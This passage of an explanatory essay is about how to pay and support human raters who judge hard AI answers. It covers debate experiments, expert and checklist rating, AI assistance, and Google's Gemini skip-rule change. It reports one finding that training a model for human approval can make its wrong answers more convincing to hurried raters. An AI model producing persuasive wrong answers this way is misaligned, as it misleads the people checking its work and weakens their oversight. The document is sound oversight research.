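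Everyone on the same task had the same pay scheme, so the study can't show whether the bonus improved accuracy. More time or effort might well have helped with the programs, because extra effort improves code checking when the checker can write more tests. In a pilot, students tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, whereas the benchmark that supplied the problems uses about 34.

Wen and colleagues also found that training a model to win human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing to people under time pressure. Raters who could check one version of a model may therefore struggle to check the next.

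### Judges of debates

Another approach is to make hard answers easier to judge. In a debate, two people or AI models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Early experiments with difficult questions about long texts found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested a single argument for each side, and the same team's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments.

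*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports more success with longer debates between people, many of them from a university debating team. The judges, who saw only the parts of a story that the debaters quoted, were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with AI debaters, in which judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help.

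Neither team paid judges for being right. Michael and colleagues paid them by the hour and ranked them on a leaderboard, using a proper scoring rule with a small deduction for each extra round. Khan and colleagues paid $35 an hour and, during training, also showed judges a score based on a proper scoring rule. Such a rule rewards honesty in theory, but many judges misunderstood it and concluded that they should always claim to be as confident as possible. The researchers removed the score and had the judges practise on a calibration game instead.

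These experiments therefore can't show what an accuracy bonus would do. But both teams studied why judges went wrong, which gives a rough idea of how many mistakes more care might have prevented. A mistake could have several causes, and the table shows only some of the causes.

| Share of wrong verdicts with this cause | Debate, Michael and colleagues | Single adviser, Michael and colleagues | Debate, Khan and colleagues | Single adviser, Khan and colleagues |
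|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge was inattentive | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | Not applicable | 52% | Not applicable | 74% |
| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |

A bonus might make judges more attentive. Ending debates too early contributed to 25% of mistaken verdicts in debates, and Michael and colleagues suggest that a stronger incentive to be right could stop judges from doing this, but they didn't test it. A bonus can't give judges evidence an adviser withholds. Someone who rates a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge with one adviser, unless the rater can look up the evidence elsewhere.

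Combining several judges' verdicts raised accuracy without a bonus. When Khan and colleagues pooled verdicts from up to six judges on the same question, giving confident verdicts more weight, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a separately generated debate, which probably made their mistakes more independent.

### Experts, checklists and AI assistance

The most direct remedy is to hire people who know the subject. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor and Surge that recruit programmers, lawyers and investment bankers to train AI models, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Whether these experts are worth the money depends on how well a cheaper rater would do. The table uses the approximate rule from the discussion of careless labels: a label that is right with probability *q* carries (2*q* − 1)² times as much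 information as one that is certain to be right. It assumes that each rater spends 20 minutes on an item, and the wages and the expert's accuracy are invented.

| Rater | Cost per label | Chance of being right | Cost per unit of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert at $150 an hour | $50 | 90% | $78 |
| Non-expert at $15 an hour, mostly guessing | $5 | 55% | $500 |
| Non-expert at $15 an hour, able to research the answer | $5 | 73% | $24 |

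An expert who costs ten times as much is worth the money if non-experts would only be guessing, but not if they can research the answer. The second case holds only if a persuasive answer doesn't mislead all the non-experts in the same way.

Experts can also write down what a good answer must contain, so that other people can check for it. A rater who couldn't assess advice on a drug interaction can still see whether the answer gives the correct maximum dose and tells the patient to avoid alcohol. With a checklist, more people can rate more accurately by trying harder, and there is a standard for awarding an accuracy bonus. But the rater will probably miss any mistake that the expert didn't foresee. The GlobalLogic worker with the 97% accuracy target complained of a similar gap.

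Help from an AI has had mixed results. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, some people read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning the model. They did better on the question the model had got wrong, but not significantly better overall. The research lists in the second experiment did not improve performance overall, perhaps because many of the suggested questions were unhelpful. Experts thought only about 40% of them would help a non-expert.

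*READY or Not* (2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. According to Recchia and colleagues, the same review found that people and AI together usually did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the formula above, since people who know less than the AI will often overrule it when it is right.

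### Skipping what the rater doesn't understand

Raters can also leave hard items to someone else. GlobalLogic used to tell people rating Google's Gemini to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, for example in coding or maths. According to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), which relays a TechCrunch report, new guidelines in December 2024 told raters not to skip such prompts, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked the knowledge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* attributes the change to an instruction from Google.

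Google replied that raters also provide valuable feedback on style and format. That is a reasonable defence if whoever analyses the ratings uses the notes to separate ratings of style from ratings of accuracy. Otherwise, a clearly written answer that recommends the wrong drug could get a high rating from someone who understood only the writing.

Employers also have some reason to limit skips. Raters paid by the task can earn more by avoiding slow items, as Mercor warns, and an employer can't easily tell whether someone skipped an item because they didn't know the answer or to save time. Shah and Zhou's "double or nothing" scheme gives raters a reason to skip honestly, but it needs gold questions. It would be simpler to pay raters for the time they spend reading an item before they pass it to a specialist.

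It is unclear whether the instruction still applies. GlobalLogic has specialists it could send hard prompts to. A Guardian report, reproduced in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, describes small groups of "super raters" with highly specialised knowledge, and some of the company's raters have doctorates in physics.

### Comparing pay schemes on hard answers

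Neither Wen and colleagues nor the two debate teams varied how they paid people for their verdicts, and Recchia and colleagues changed the instructions along with the pay. A better test would randomly assign people to earn a piece rate, an hourly wage, or an hourly wage plus a bonus for correct verdicts. All three groups would check the same hard answers and decide how long to spend on each. Including easier answers would show whether the bonus stops working as the task gets harder.

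The researchers would have to count missed faults separately from wrongly rejected good answers, because people who accept everything can look accurate. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, the scores of people who saw the AI's answers typically varied by about six percentage points. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 65 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two pay schemes. Each person in the first wave earned $840 for 48 questions, so three groups would cost roughly $160,000 at that rate. Detecting a similar difference in how many faults people catch would take a larger experiment, since only a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong.
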